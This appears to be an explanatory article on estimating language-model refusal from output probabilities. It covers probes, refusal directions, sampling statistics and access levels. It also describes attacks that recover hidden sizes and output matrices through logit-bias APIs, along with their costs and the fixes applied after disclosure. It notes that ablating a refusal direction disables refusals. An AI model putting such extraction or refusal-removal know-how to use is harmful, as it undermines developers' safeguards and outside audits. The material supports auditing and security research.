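# How much of a language model's refusal behavior can be read from its output probabilities

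## Refusal, output probabilities and the four levels of access

Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a violent crime. People outside the company that built a model often want to know more than whether it refused once, such as how close it came to answering, whether it would refuse a similar request, or whether its tendency to refuse would survive further training. What they can learn depends on their level of access. Most users see only text. Some also see a short list of words the model might have produced next, with a probability for each, and a few can inspect the numbers inside the model. The text, the probabilities and the internal numbers all come from the same computation.

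### From prompt to response

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps a hundred thousand entries. Software first wraps the user's question in a chat template, a handful of special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the reply should begin. The model then turns each token into a long list of numbers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes how every layer of the model adds to that list, partly by drawing in information from earlier tokens and partly by transforming what is already there. The list at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state. A model with 32 layers that reads a 50-token prompt computes 1,600 hidden states before it writes anything.

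At the last token of the template, a final matrix converts the last hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. They can be any size, positive or negative, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For example, in an invented vocabulary of four tokens, the exponentials of the logits add up to 31.19, and each token's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by that sum.

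| Possible first token | Logit | Exponential | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.644 | −0.44 |
| "Sure" | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.237 | −1.44 |
| "Here" | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.087 | −2.44 |
| "The" | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.032 | −3.44 |

The last column gives the natural logarithm of each probability, the form companies usually report. A value near zero means the token is very likely. Adding the same amount to all four logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities determine the differences between the logits but not the logits themselves.

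The system then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it draws a token that marks the end of the response. Before the softmax, the system divides the logits by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 2, the probability of "I" in the example falls from 0.644 to 0.455, while that of "The" rises from 0.032 to 0.102. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) labels the greedy response and the sampled responses to a prompt separately, because one can be a refusal while another is an answer.

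### Refusal probability

No single token is a refusal. "I" can open a sentence that declines and a sentence that helps, and "Sure" can open a reply that turns back after a line or two. Refusal is a property of the whole response, and the refusal probability of a prompt is the chance that a response sampled for it is a refusal. Written out, with $x$ for the prompt and $R$ for the set of all refusing responses:

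$$P(\text{refusal} \mid x) = \sum_{y \in R} \; \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The product is the probability of one complete response $y$ of $T$ tokens, found by multiplying the probability of each token given the tokens before it. The sum adds up these products for every response that refuses.

Suppose that, in the four-token example, refusals make up 90% of the responses that open with "I", 2% of those that open with "Sure", none of those that open with "Here" and 30% of those that open with "The". The refusal probability is then 0.644 × 0.9 + 0.237 × 0.02 + 0.032 × 0.3, or about 0.594. An observer who saw only the first-token probabilities could not have calculated this number. It also depends on the sampling settings, since changing the temperature changes every term.

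Researchers can't compute the full sum for a real model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 to the power of 500 different sequences of 100 tokens. They estimate it, most directly by sampling many responses and counting the refusals. With 100 responses and a true value of 0.594, the standard error of this estimate is about five percentage points. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, replace $R$ with a preset list of phrases such as "I cannot" and "I apologize" and add up the model's probabilities for them. Most of these phrases are openings, so the total misses refusals that are worded differently and includes replies that apologise and then help. A first-token refusal score, which is the probability or logit of the tokens that usually open a refusal, takes even less computation. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*,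 use the log-probability of "I can't" in a similar role, but they check it against judgments of complete responses, which they treat as the truth.

### What counts as a refusal

Sorting responses into refusals and answers takes judgment, because a model can say it will not help and then help, or agree to help and then not do so. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, therefore classify responses by what they provide. A response counts as full compliance, partial compliance (the user gets a recognisable part of what they asked for) or non-compliance.

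Partial answers are the hardest responses to classify. The scheme in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) has a category for responses that look cooperative but are deliberately vague, with no statement that the model is holding anything back. A method that searches for stock refusal phrases would count such a response as an answer. Arditi and colleagues use such a method for one of their two scores and point out its limits. It counts a response as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry", whatever comes after. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) gives each response a main label and separately flags any response that contains both refusal language and a real attempt to answer.

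Some replies redirect the user to something safer. Li and colleagues distinguish offering an alternative from providing it, but both are non-compliance if the user does not get what they requested. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different test. Its judge first checks whether the response gives usable help towards a harmful goal. Only a response that does not can be labelled a refusal, either for explicitly refusing or for safely redirecting the user. Studies that classify these replies differently will report different refusal rates for the same responses, so their figures are not directly comparable.

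A model may decline a harmless factual question because it lacks the answer, often in wording close to that of a safety refusal. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) takes its title from the distinction between these two kinds of refusal. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) asks the refused questions again, with an instruction that requires an answer, to find out which ones the model could have answered.

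Recognising that a request is harmful is also different from refusing it. A model can encode that a request is harmful and still comply, and it can refuse a harmless request, such as Lu and colleagues' example of a user asking how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). The harm representation is the part of the hidden state that encodes whether a request is harmful, and it is distinct from whatever encodes that a refusal is coming. Labels on text cannot separate the two. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* records whether a response acknowledges harm in words and draws no conclusion about what the model recognised internally.

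Finally, a provider may run a separate filter that blocks a request before the model's reply reaches the user. Li and colleagues received error messages from some of these blocks and left them out of their analysis. These blocks are worth separating from refusals because the filter's decision may not be reflected in the model's own probabilities.

### Who can see what

Four access levels cover what an observer may see of the process.

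| Access level | What the observer sees | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | Complete responses | Any user of a chat app or API |
| Top-k log-probabilities | The text, plus the k likeliest tokens at each position and their log-probabilities | Users of some APIs, for some models |
| Full logits | The score of every token in the vocabulary at each position | The developer, anyone who runs an open-weight model, a few outside evaluators |
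| Internal states | Hidden states at every layer, as well as the logits | The developer, anyone who runs an open-weight model, outside evaluators with special arrangements |

An API is the interface through which programs send prompts to a company's model. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* interface lets users read part of the output distribution by requesting up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. Users can also shift the distribution by adding a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of any chosen token before sampling. Google introduced a similar option for requesting likely tokens from its Gemini models in July 2025, also with a maximum of 20 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*).

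Support for log-probabilities varies by model. OpenAI warns that the available settings differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before replying. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message rejecting requests for log-probabilities from reasoning models, but reports getting some from GPT-5.1. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) lists Anthropic's Claude among the models whose API returned no log-probabilities.

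An observer who can't see log-probabilities can still estimate them. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* does this by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often each token comes next. This works well for likely tokens but poorly for rare ones. A token with a probability of one in a thousand will be absent from about nine in ten batches of 100 samples. Top-k access gives exact probabilities for the k most likely tokens, but only a combined total for the rest. With k set to 2 in the four-token example, the observer learns the probabilities of "I" and "Sure" and can deduce that the other two tokens add up to 0.119, but not the probability of each.

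Observers rarely have access to a model's full logits without its internal states. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, can compute both, and most companies that keep their weights private release at most the top few log-probabilities. This level of access is still useful to study separately because it is the upper limit on what any observer could learn from the model's output at a given position.

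Auditors use three coarser categories of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs and study outputs, grey-box access as a limited view of the inner workings, and white-box access as full access, including to weights. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues classify log-probabilities, logits and some views of hidden states as grey-box access. They report that AI companies often limit outside evaluators to black-box access. The ordering of the levels is undisputed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that someone with the weights can always obtain the log-probabilities, and that log-probabilities reveal more than text does.

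### Probes, refusal directions and distillation

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a property from a model's hidden states or logits. For instance, Howard and colleagues fit a probe that estimates the chance of a greedy refusal from the hidden state $h$ at the last token of the prompt. The estimate is $\sigma(w^{\top}h + b)$, where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are learned in training and $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) stress in *What do your logits know?* that the model may not use it.

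A refusal direction is the difference between two average hidden states. Arditi and colleagues, who found that removing it stops models from refusing, subtract the average for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, subtracts the average for requests the model answers from the average for requests it refuses, and measures harm separately. In a typical set of prompts, the harmful requests are mostly the refused ones, so a direction computed from harmful and harmless instructions may capture both harmfulness and refusal. A model may also have more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) works with eleven.

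Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In text distillation, the student learns to reproduce text sampled from the teacher, so access to sampled text is enough. In logit distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities, either all of them or the top k, so this requires one of the higher access levels.

### Three different questions

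"Can refusal be read from a model's outputs?" can mean at least three things:

- (a) Will the model refuse this prompt?
- (b) How would it behave on other prompts, or after further training?
- (c) What inside the model causes the refusal?

The answer may differ for each question. Question (a) concerns one model, one prompt and one group of settings. The next-token probabilities across every possible continuation fully determine the refusal probability, and an observer who sees only the text can estimate it with enough samples. It is still unclear how much of that sampling an observer could avoid by looking only at the probabilities of the first token or the top 20 candidates.

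Question (b) requires more evidence, because two models could give identical probabilities on every prompt an observer has tried and still differ on the next one, or respond differently to the same further training. Distillation is one way to investigate this. If a student learns only from a teacher's answers to ordinary requests and then refuses harmful ones more often than a comparable student without that training, the answers must have contained something that affects refusal, whether or not a reader could have found it.

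For (c), researchers have to change a hidden state and see whether the response changes with it, which requires access to the inside of the model. A good prediction is not enough to identify a cause, because different internal computations can produce the same logits, and a probe may predict refusals from a feature that merely accompanies them, such as the topic of the request.

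## What output probabilities contain in theory, and what has been recovered through APIs

An observer can predict refusals from a model's output probabilities only if those probabilities carry information about the model's internal state. Linear algebra shows that the full set of logits at a single token position holds nearly everything in the last hidden state at that position. The logits hold information from earlier layers only if that information reaches the last hidden state.

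### From the last hidden state to the logits

Before the final matrix converts the last hidden state into logits, nearly all current language models rescale that state to a standard size, a step called normalisation. The logits are then:

$$z = Wh$$

Here $h$ is the normalised hidden state, a list of $d$ numbers, and $W$ is the final matrix, with $V$ rows and $d$ columns. Each row is a token's vector. A token's logit is the dot product of its vector with $h$, found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results.

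A language model's vocabulary is usually much larger than its hidden state. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the LLaMA models, which have 32,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers, and puts GPT-4's vocabulary at about 100,000 tokens. A model with 100,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096 computes 100,000 logits from 4,096 numbers, so it can never produce most combinations of logits. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) proves that the logits for all prompts lie in one subspace of at most $d$ dimensions, where $d$ is the hidden size. Researchers call this restriction the softmax bottleneck.

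The bottleneck limits what a model can express, but it helps an observer, who has 100,000 equations for 4,096 unknowns. Anyone who knows $W$ and sees all the logits can usually solve for $h$. Log-probabilities are almost as good. Subtracting their average removes the constant that softmax leaves undetermined:

$$\log p_i - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V} \log p_j = (w_i - \bar{w}) \cdot h$$

Here $w_i$ is the vector of token $i$ and $\bar{w}$ is the average of all the token vectors. The equations have a single solution if the centred vectors have full rank, meaning that every change in $h$ alters at least one of the centred values. Real models come close to this condition. Carlini and colleagues estimated the hidden size of six open-weight models from their logits and came within one of the true value for all but GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions but in effect uses 757.

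An observer can therefore rewrite any linear probe on the normalised final state $h$ as a linear probe on the log-probabilities. The probe computes a weighted sum of the entries of $h$, and each entry is a weighted sum of centred log-probabilities.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, and the normalised state after some prompt is (2, 1).

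| Token | Vector | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.681 | −0.38 |
| "Sure" | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.251 | −1.38 |
| "Here" | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.034 | −3.38 |
| "The" | (0, −1) | −1 | 0.034 | −3.38 |

A researcher with access to the hidden state trains a refusal probe and gets the weights (1, −1). The probe's score for this prompt is 2 − 1 = 1. The vector of "I" minus the vector of "Sure" is also (1, −1), so the score always equals the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Sure". Someone who sees only log-probabilities can get the same score by subtracting the log-probability of "Sure" from that of "I", which gives −0.38 − (−1.38) = 1.

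A probe with weights (1, 1) would give a score of 3, which equals the gap between "I" and "The". This gap is again visible in the log-probabilities, but "The" is one of the two least likely tokens, so a list of the top two would omit it.

The log-probabilities also reveal the whole state. The gap between "Sure" and "The" is twice the second number, so a gap of 2 means the second number is 1. The gap between "I" and "Sure" is the first number minus the second, so a gap of 1 means the first number is 2. The log-probability of "Here" adds no information, because the other three log-probabilities determine it.

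By the same reasoning, a top-k list of twenty log-probabilities is far too small to determine 4,096 numbers, because it gives only 19 gaps between tokens and the total probability of all the other tokens. A probe can still be read from the list if its direction matches the gaps between likely tokens. This would be true for refusal if the difference between a coming refusal and a coming answer were mostly the difference between "I" and "Sure".

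### What the output leaves out

Even full logits don't capture everything in the last layer. An observer who sees only probabilities can't detect a change in that layer's state that raises every logit by the same amount.

Normalisation also discards the length of the hidden state. If it maps (4, 2) to (2, 1), it also maps (20, 10) to (2, 1). A probe trained on the state before normalisation could score the two states differently, even though their logits are identical.

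Rounding hides directions that only weakly affect the logits. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. A change in the state that shifts logits in this range by 0.01 would leave more than 90% of them unchanged after rounding. An observer could detect such a shift by pooling thousands of tokens, but a small enough effect would still be undetectable.

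The largest loss of information is probably from the earlier layers. A middle layer might represent that a request is harmful, and why, while later layers keep only enough of this to make "I" the most likely next token. Different middle-layer states can therefore produce the same logits. Information can also be stored in the hidden states of earlier tokens and used in later steps of the computation, so it might strongly affect the tenth token of the reply without affecting the first.

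### Information a reader can use

Claude Shannon's mutual information, the usual measure of how much one thing reveals about another, is not very useful here because it assumes a reader with unlimited ability to compute. An auditor normally knows the prompt, and the prompt and the model's weights together determine every hidden state and logit up to the start of the reply. In Shannon's sense, therefore, the prompt already contains all the information about the model's refusal probability, and the logits and hidden states can't add any. This doesn't help an auditor who has no practical way to calculate that probability from the prompt.

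Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, offer a more suitable measure. They first specify a family of predictors $\mathcal{V}$ that the reader is able to use, such as all linear probes. The usable information that $X$ provides about $Y$ is the amount by which the best of these predictors improves when it can see $X$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

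Each $H$ is the lowest average prediction error the family can reach, where error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct outcome. Suppose a model refuses half of a set of prompts. Without any input, the best prediction is 50% every time, for an error of one bit per prompt. If the best linear probe on some hidden state always gives 90% to the correct outcome, the error falls to 0.15 bits, so the state contains 0.85 bits of information that a linear probe can use.

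Processing can increase usable information, but never Shannon information. A linear probe on the raw text of a prompt may predict refusals poorly while one on a middle layer of the model predicts them well, because the model has already done the difficult computation by that layer. Refusals may become harder to predict again from later layers.

A linear probe gets at least as much usable information from the full log-probabilities as from the normalised final state, provided that the token vectors have full rank and there is plenty of training data. With few examples, a probe on the log-probabilities, with 100,000 weights, is harder to train than one on the state, with 4,096, unless the observer first uses $W$ to convert the logits back into the state. The algebra doesn't settle how the logits compare with earlier layers, or what a probe can do with only the top 20 tokens. Answering those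 questions requires measuring probe accuracy.

### From one token to whole responses

A refusal is a property of a whole response, while the softmax bottleneck concerns one token at a time. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, look for similar structure across many tokens by arranging a model's logits in a much larger matrix. Each row is a "history" $h$, such as a prompt. Each column combines a "future" $f$, such as the opening words of a possible reply, with a next token $z$. The entry is the centred logit of $z$ after the model has read $h$ followed by $f$:

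$$\mathcal{L}_{h,(f,z)} = \log p(z \mid h, f) - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{z'} \log p(z' \mid h, f)$$

If the columns cover every future up to some length, a prompt's row is enough to calculate the probability of every reply of that length, and therefore of a refusal. The rank of the matrix is the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums produce all the others. A rank of 500 would mean that 500 numbers per prompt capture the prompt's whole effect on the reply. The softmax bottleneck doesn't imply that such a summary exists, because it applies to each future separately.

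Golowich and colleagues built parts of this matrix for five small open-weight models, using up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures and keeping 50 likely tokens for each future. They measured its singular values, which show how much each extra dimension contributes. The $i$-th singular value fell roughly in proportion to $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ about 0.536 for OLMo-7b. When $\alpha$ is above 0.5, a fixed rank is enough for a given relative error however large the matrix becomes, but below 0.5 the rank has to grow with the matrix. An untrained copy of OLMo-1b had an exponent of 0.374, so this low-rank structure seems to come from training.

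A few hundred numbers are not enough to reproduce the model, even though it is described as "low rank". With an exponent of 0.536, the relative error shrinks in proportion to the rank to the power of −0.036, so halving it would take more than 200 million times the rank. The error falls faster on other measures. A second paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), reports that the average error in the individual logits of OLMo2-1b fell roughly as the rank to the power of −0.1, for ranks between 5 and 500. Even at that rate, a hundredfold increase in rank removes only about 37% of the error.

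One experiment in the first paper is directly relevant to how much an observer can learn from the first token. The researchers approximated a target text's row as a weighted sum of other rows, then used those weights to generate 15-token continuations. When they chose the weights by matching only the next-token logits, the predictions were good for the first token of the continuation and much worse for later ones. When they matched the logits after many different futures, the predictions were better than every baseline, including one from an earlier stage of the model's training. The target texts came from wiki pages, not chat requests, so the experiment didn't test refusal, but it does show that a text can affect later tokens in ways that aren't visible in the next-token logits.

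Both papers also prove results about learning a model from its outputs. If the matrix has exactly low rank, an algorithm that can request the logits after any sequence can build a close copy of the model efficiently (in polynomial time). Sampled text alone is not enough in the worst case, because even a model of rank 2 can encode noisy parity, a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve from random samples. In theory, then, logits can let an observer learn things that would be impractical to learn from samples, even though unlimited samples would eventually reveal the same probabilities.

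The second paper extends the proof to models with approximately low rank, but real models don't yet meet its conditions. The theorem requires the error to fall as a large power of the rank, whereas the measured power was about 0.1. Golowich and colleagues ran a simplified version of the algorithm on a tiny model trained on children's stories. With a rank of 4,000, the copy produced readable but odd sentences, such as "He was very upset, but he still soundly looked down the newspaper".

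These guarantees are also hard to apply to refusal, because they limit the total difference between the copy and the original over sequences that the original would produce by itself. Harmful requests may be very rare among those sequences. If they make up one in a million, a copy could answer every one that the original refuses, and the total difference would still be at most one in a million.

### What researchers recovered through APIs

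Commercial APIs have rarely offered full logits, but in 2024 two teams independently showed how to reconstruct them from some APIs that returned the top few log-probabilities and let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. Once an observer has more sets of full logits than the hidden state has dimensions, every new set is a weighted sum of earlier ones, so the number of linearly independent sets equals the hidden size.

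Carlini and colleagues also used the same data to recover the output matrix $W$ up to a linear transformation. They obtained $WG$, where $G$ is an unknown $d \times d$ matrix. With OpenAI's permission, they tested five of its models, and OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden sizes were correct.

| Model | Team | Hidden size | Cost of finding hidden size | Cost of output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
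| ada | Carlini and colleagues | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | Carlini and colleagues | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | Carlini and colleagues | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Carlini and colleagues | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Carlini and colleagues | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | Finlayson and colleagues | About 4,096 | Under $1,000 | Not reported |

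Where the table gives an estimate, the team worked out the cost but did not extract the matrix, to protect the model's weights.

The hidden size of 4,096 is partly a guess. Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 sets of outputs and found between 4,600 and 4,650 independent ones. They suggested 4,096 because hidden sizes are traditionally powers of two and because any faulty outputs would have inflated the count. However, babbage-002 has a hidden size of 1,536, which is not a power of two, and this weakens the first reason.

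Once an observer has mapped the subspace, each further full output takes far fewer API calls. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that, for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, the number would fall from at least 20,000 calls per output to about 800. Top-k access with a logit bias therefore came close to full-logit access for anyone willing to pay for the calls.

The subspace also works as a signature of the model. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open-weight models with many published training checkpoints. The output of one checkpoint fitted that checkpoint's subspace and no other, not even those of the checkpoints just before and after it. They proposed using this to detect unannounced updates:

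- If neither the logits nor the subspace changes, the provider has not updated the model.
- If the logits change but the subspace does not, the provider may have changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model.
- If the whole subspace changes, the provider has probably retrained the full model.

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to prevent the extraction or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested several defenses, including removing the logit bias, forbidding its use together with log-probabilities, and adding noise. Hiding log-probabilities while keeping the bias would not prevent extraction, because the researchers could still recover logits from the chosen tokens alone, although their best method needed about 15 times as many queries.

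### Recovering the constant that softmax removes

Until recently, these methods could recover only differences between logits. The constant that softmax removes seemed unrecoverable, because in exact arithmetic it affects neither the probabilities nor which token ranks highest after a bias is added. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, October 2026) shows that rounding can reveal it. Large floating-point numbers are spaced farther apart than small ones, so adding the same bias to 30 and to 29.875 can produce different rounding errors. As a result, two sets of logits with identical probabilities can have different top tokens after the same bias is added.

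Chen and Gong tested an adaptive version of their method on a small open-weight model, Qwen3-0.6B, running in three widely used serving programs. They recovered the exact logits of a pair of tokens for all 128 inputs in each program, using an average of 118.5 API calls per input. One exact logit and the differences between logits are enough to work out all the others. They ran all of these tests on their own servers and did not measure how many commercial services have the same weakness. As a simple fix, they subtracted the largest logit from all the others before adding any bias. This removed every difference they had been able to detect and changed none of the model's choices in 9,216 tests with random biases.

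The constant may add little to what an observer can learn about refusal. In a model with 260,000 parameters, Chen and Gong could predict the average logit almost perfectly from the differences between logits. This agrees with the algebra, which implies that if the differences determine the hidden state, they also determine the constant. An observer would still need to learn the relationship from other inputs. The constant would matter more in a model where part of the hidden state shifted all the logits equally and had no other effect.

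### What providers return today

Reasoning models have brought the biggest recent change in access to log-probabilities. In its guide *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so those two don't return log-probabilities. The policy seems to predate GPT-6. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user says that no reasoning model has provided log-probabilities since o1-preview, OpenAI's first.

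| Provider | Log-probabilities | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 20 per position, on some models | No |
| Google | Up to 20 per position, on some models and interfaces | Documented for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can reason before replying |
| Anthropic | None through its OpenAI-compatible interface | No |

The evidence for Google is less complete. Dong's tutorial uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that Google's newer interface lacks the settings for log-probabilities.

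Anthropic lets developers call Claude with software written for OpenAI's API. The Chinese edition of its compatibility guide, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the log-probability field in Claude's responses as always empty. An older version of the guide lists the corresponding request option as ignored.

OpenAI still documents the logit bias parameter that the 2024 studies relied on, but outsiders can often get only sampled text from the strongest closed models.

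### What this recovery reveals about refusal

None of the extraction studies measured refusal. However, an observer who has $WG$ and the full logits for a prompt can calculate $G^{-1}h$, the model's normalised last hidden state after an unknown linear transformation. This is enough to train a new refusal probe, because every weighted sum of the entries of $h$ is also a weighted sum of the entries of $G^{-1}h$. The observer could label prompts by sampling responses, with some sampling error, and fit the probe without access to the model's internals.

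The unknown transformation matters more for other uses. An observer couldn't apply a refusal direction the developer found in the original coordinates to the transformed state. The angle between two directions, such as those for harm and refusal, would also be unreliable because the transformation can change it.

The output matrix on its own reveals almost nothing about which requests a model refuses. In a model with 7 billion parameters, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096, the matrix contains about 410 million numbers, or 6% of the parameters. It converts hidden states into token scores, while earlier layers determine whether a request leads to a state that favours "I" or "Sure". Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract those layers, because their calculations are not linear. A developer could retrain the earlier layers until the model no longer refused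 anything, without changing the matrix that an observer would recover.

Update detection has a similar limit. An auditor could infer from a change in the logits that a provider had altered something, but would then have to test the model again to find out whether its refusals had changed.

A logit bias can't show what causes a refusal, because at each token position it takes effect only after the model has computed all its hidden states.

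## Measuring refusal from the first token and from repeated samples

Counting refusals in repeated samples measures a prompt's refusal probability directly, but with sampling error. A first-token refusal score needs only one request and has no sampling error, but it measures how a response starts, which can differ from whether the full response is a refusal.

### Counting refusals

The observer sends the same prompt $n$ times with the same settings and estimates the refusal probability as the share of responses that are refusals. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

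Rare refusals are easy to miss. If the refusal probability is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent samples contain no refusals is $(1-p)^n$. If a model refuses a harmless medical question one time in 50, the chance of seeing no refusals in 100 samples is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%.

| True refusal probability | Chance of no refusals in 100 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
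|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | 149 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 29,956 |

An observer who has seen no refusals can also work backwards, to the largest refusal probability that would still produce this result 5% of the time:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 100 samples, this upper bound is about 3%. A hundred answers in a row are therefore good evidence that the model rarely refuses the prompt, but the refusal probability could still be 2% rather than zero. The same arithmetic applies to a harmful prompt that a model nearly always refuses, where the rare event is an answer.

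These calculations assume that every label is correct. For *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, an early study of ChatGPT, Reuter and Schulze (2023) labelled 1,706 responses by hand and found a continuum from compliance to refusal, which they divided into eight types. To train a classifier, they had to merge most of these types into two classes. They counted as refusals 215 responses that answered a more acceptable question and 21 that disowned an answer and then gave it. Their best classifier identified refusals from the response text with 96.5% accuracy. Another classifier, which predicted refusals from the prompt alone, reached 75.9%.

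An accuracy of 96.5% is enough to estimate a refusal probability near 50%, but far too low to estimate one near zero. Even a classifier that mislabels 0.1% of answers as refusals would produce about 30 false refusals in 30,000 samples. If the true refusal probability were 1 in 10,000, those samples would contain about three real refusals.

### How much refusals vary between samples

Many safety tests send each prompt once and record the result. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often this is misleading by sending 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, once at each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (the starting values for the random draws), giving 70,080 responses. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.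 Larsen counted a prompt as "flipping" if its responses did not all get the same label.

| Model | Prompts that flip in 5 samples, temperature 0 | Prompts that flip in 5 samples, temperature 1 | Prompts that flip in all 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

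A model can flip between refusing and not refusing a prompt even if it almost always refuses. If it refuses 99% of the time, the chance of getting at least one other response is 5% with five samples and 18% with 20. Flip rates rise with the number of samples, so they are not comparable between studies that use different numbers.

Many of the flips were also between refusals and partial answers. The average flip rate across the four models was 24.9% with three labels. It fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial answers as compliance, and to 11.4% when he counted them as refusals.

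The flips at temperature 0 are surprising because greedy decoding involves no random draws. Larsen found that Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text for all five seeds on 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B on only 17.6%. The likely cause is rounding error, which varies because graphics processors can add numbers in a different order from one run to the next. This changes the logits slightly and sometimes changes the top token. Some of the flips came from the judge, Claude, which sometimes labeled identical texts differently. It did so on 1 of the 643 prompts where all five Llama texts were identical, and on 9 of the 154 for Qwen 2.5.

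Larsen also found that a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of five responses at the same temperature 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. Both figures are slightly inflated because the single response is one of the five that determine the majority.

The unstable prompts were concentrated in a few subjects. The majority label covered fewer than 16 of the 20 responses for 89.3% of the 112 requests involving copyright, but for none of the 15 prompts about self-harm. A single sample may be enough for a request that a model clearly treats as forbidden, but an auditor studying borderline requests has to sample repeatedly or use the probabilities.

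### First-token scores

Arditi and colleagues observed that each model opens most of its refusals with one of a few phrases. They made a set $\mathcal{R}$ of the tokens that begin those phrases and added up the probabilities of these tokens at the start of the response:

$$P_{\text{refusal}} = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} p_t$$

For Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3, $\mathcal{R}$ contains only the token for "I". For Qwen, it contains "I" and "As", the first word of "As an AI".

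In the earlier example with four possible first tokens, "I" had a probability of 0.644, and the true refusal probability was 0.594. Using 0.644 as the refusal score wrongly includes 0.064, because a tenth of the responses that open with "I" are answers, and misses 0.014, because some refusals open with "Sure" or "The". The two errors partly cancel here, but they may not for other prompts.

Sums of probabilities are hard to compare near 0 and 1, so Arditi and colleagues convert them to log-odds:

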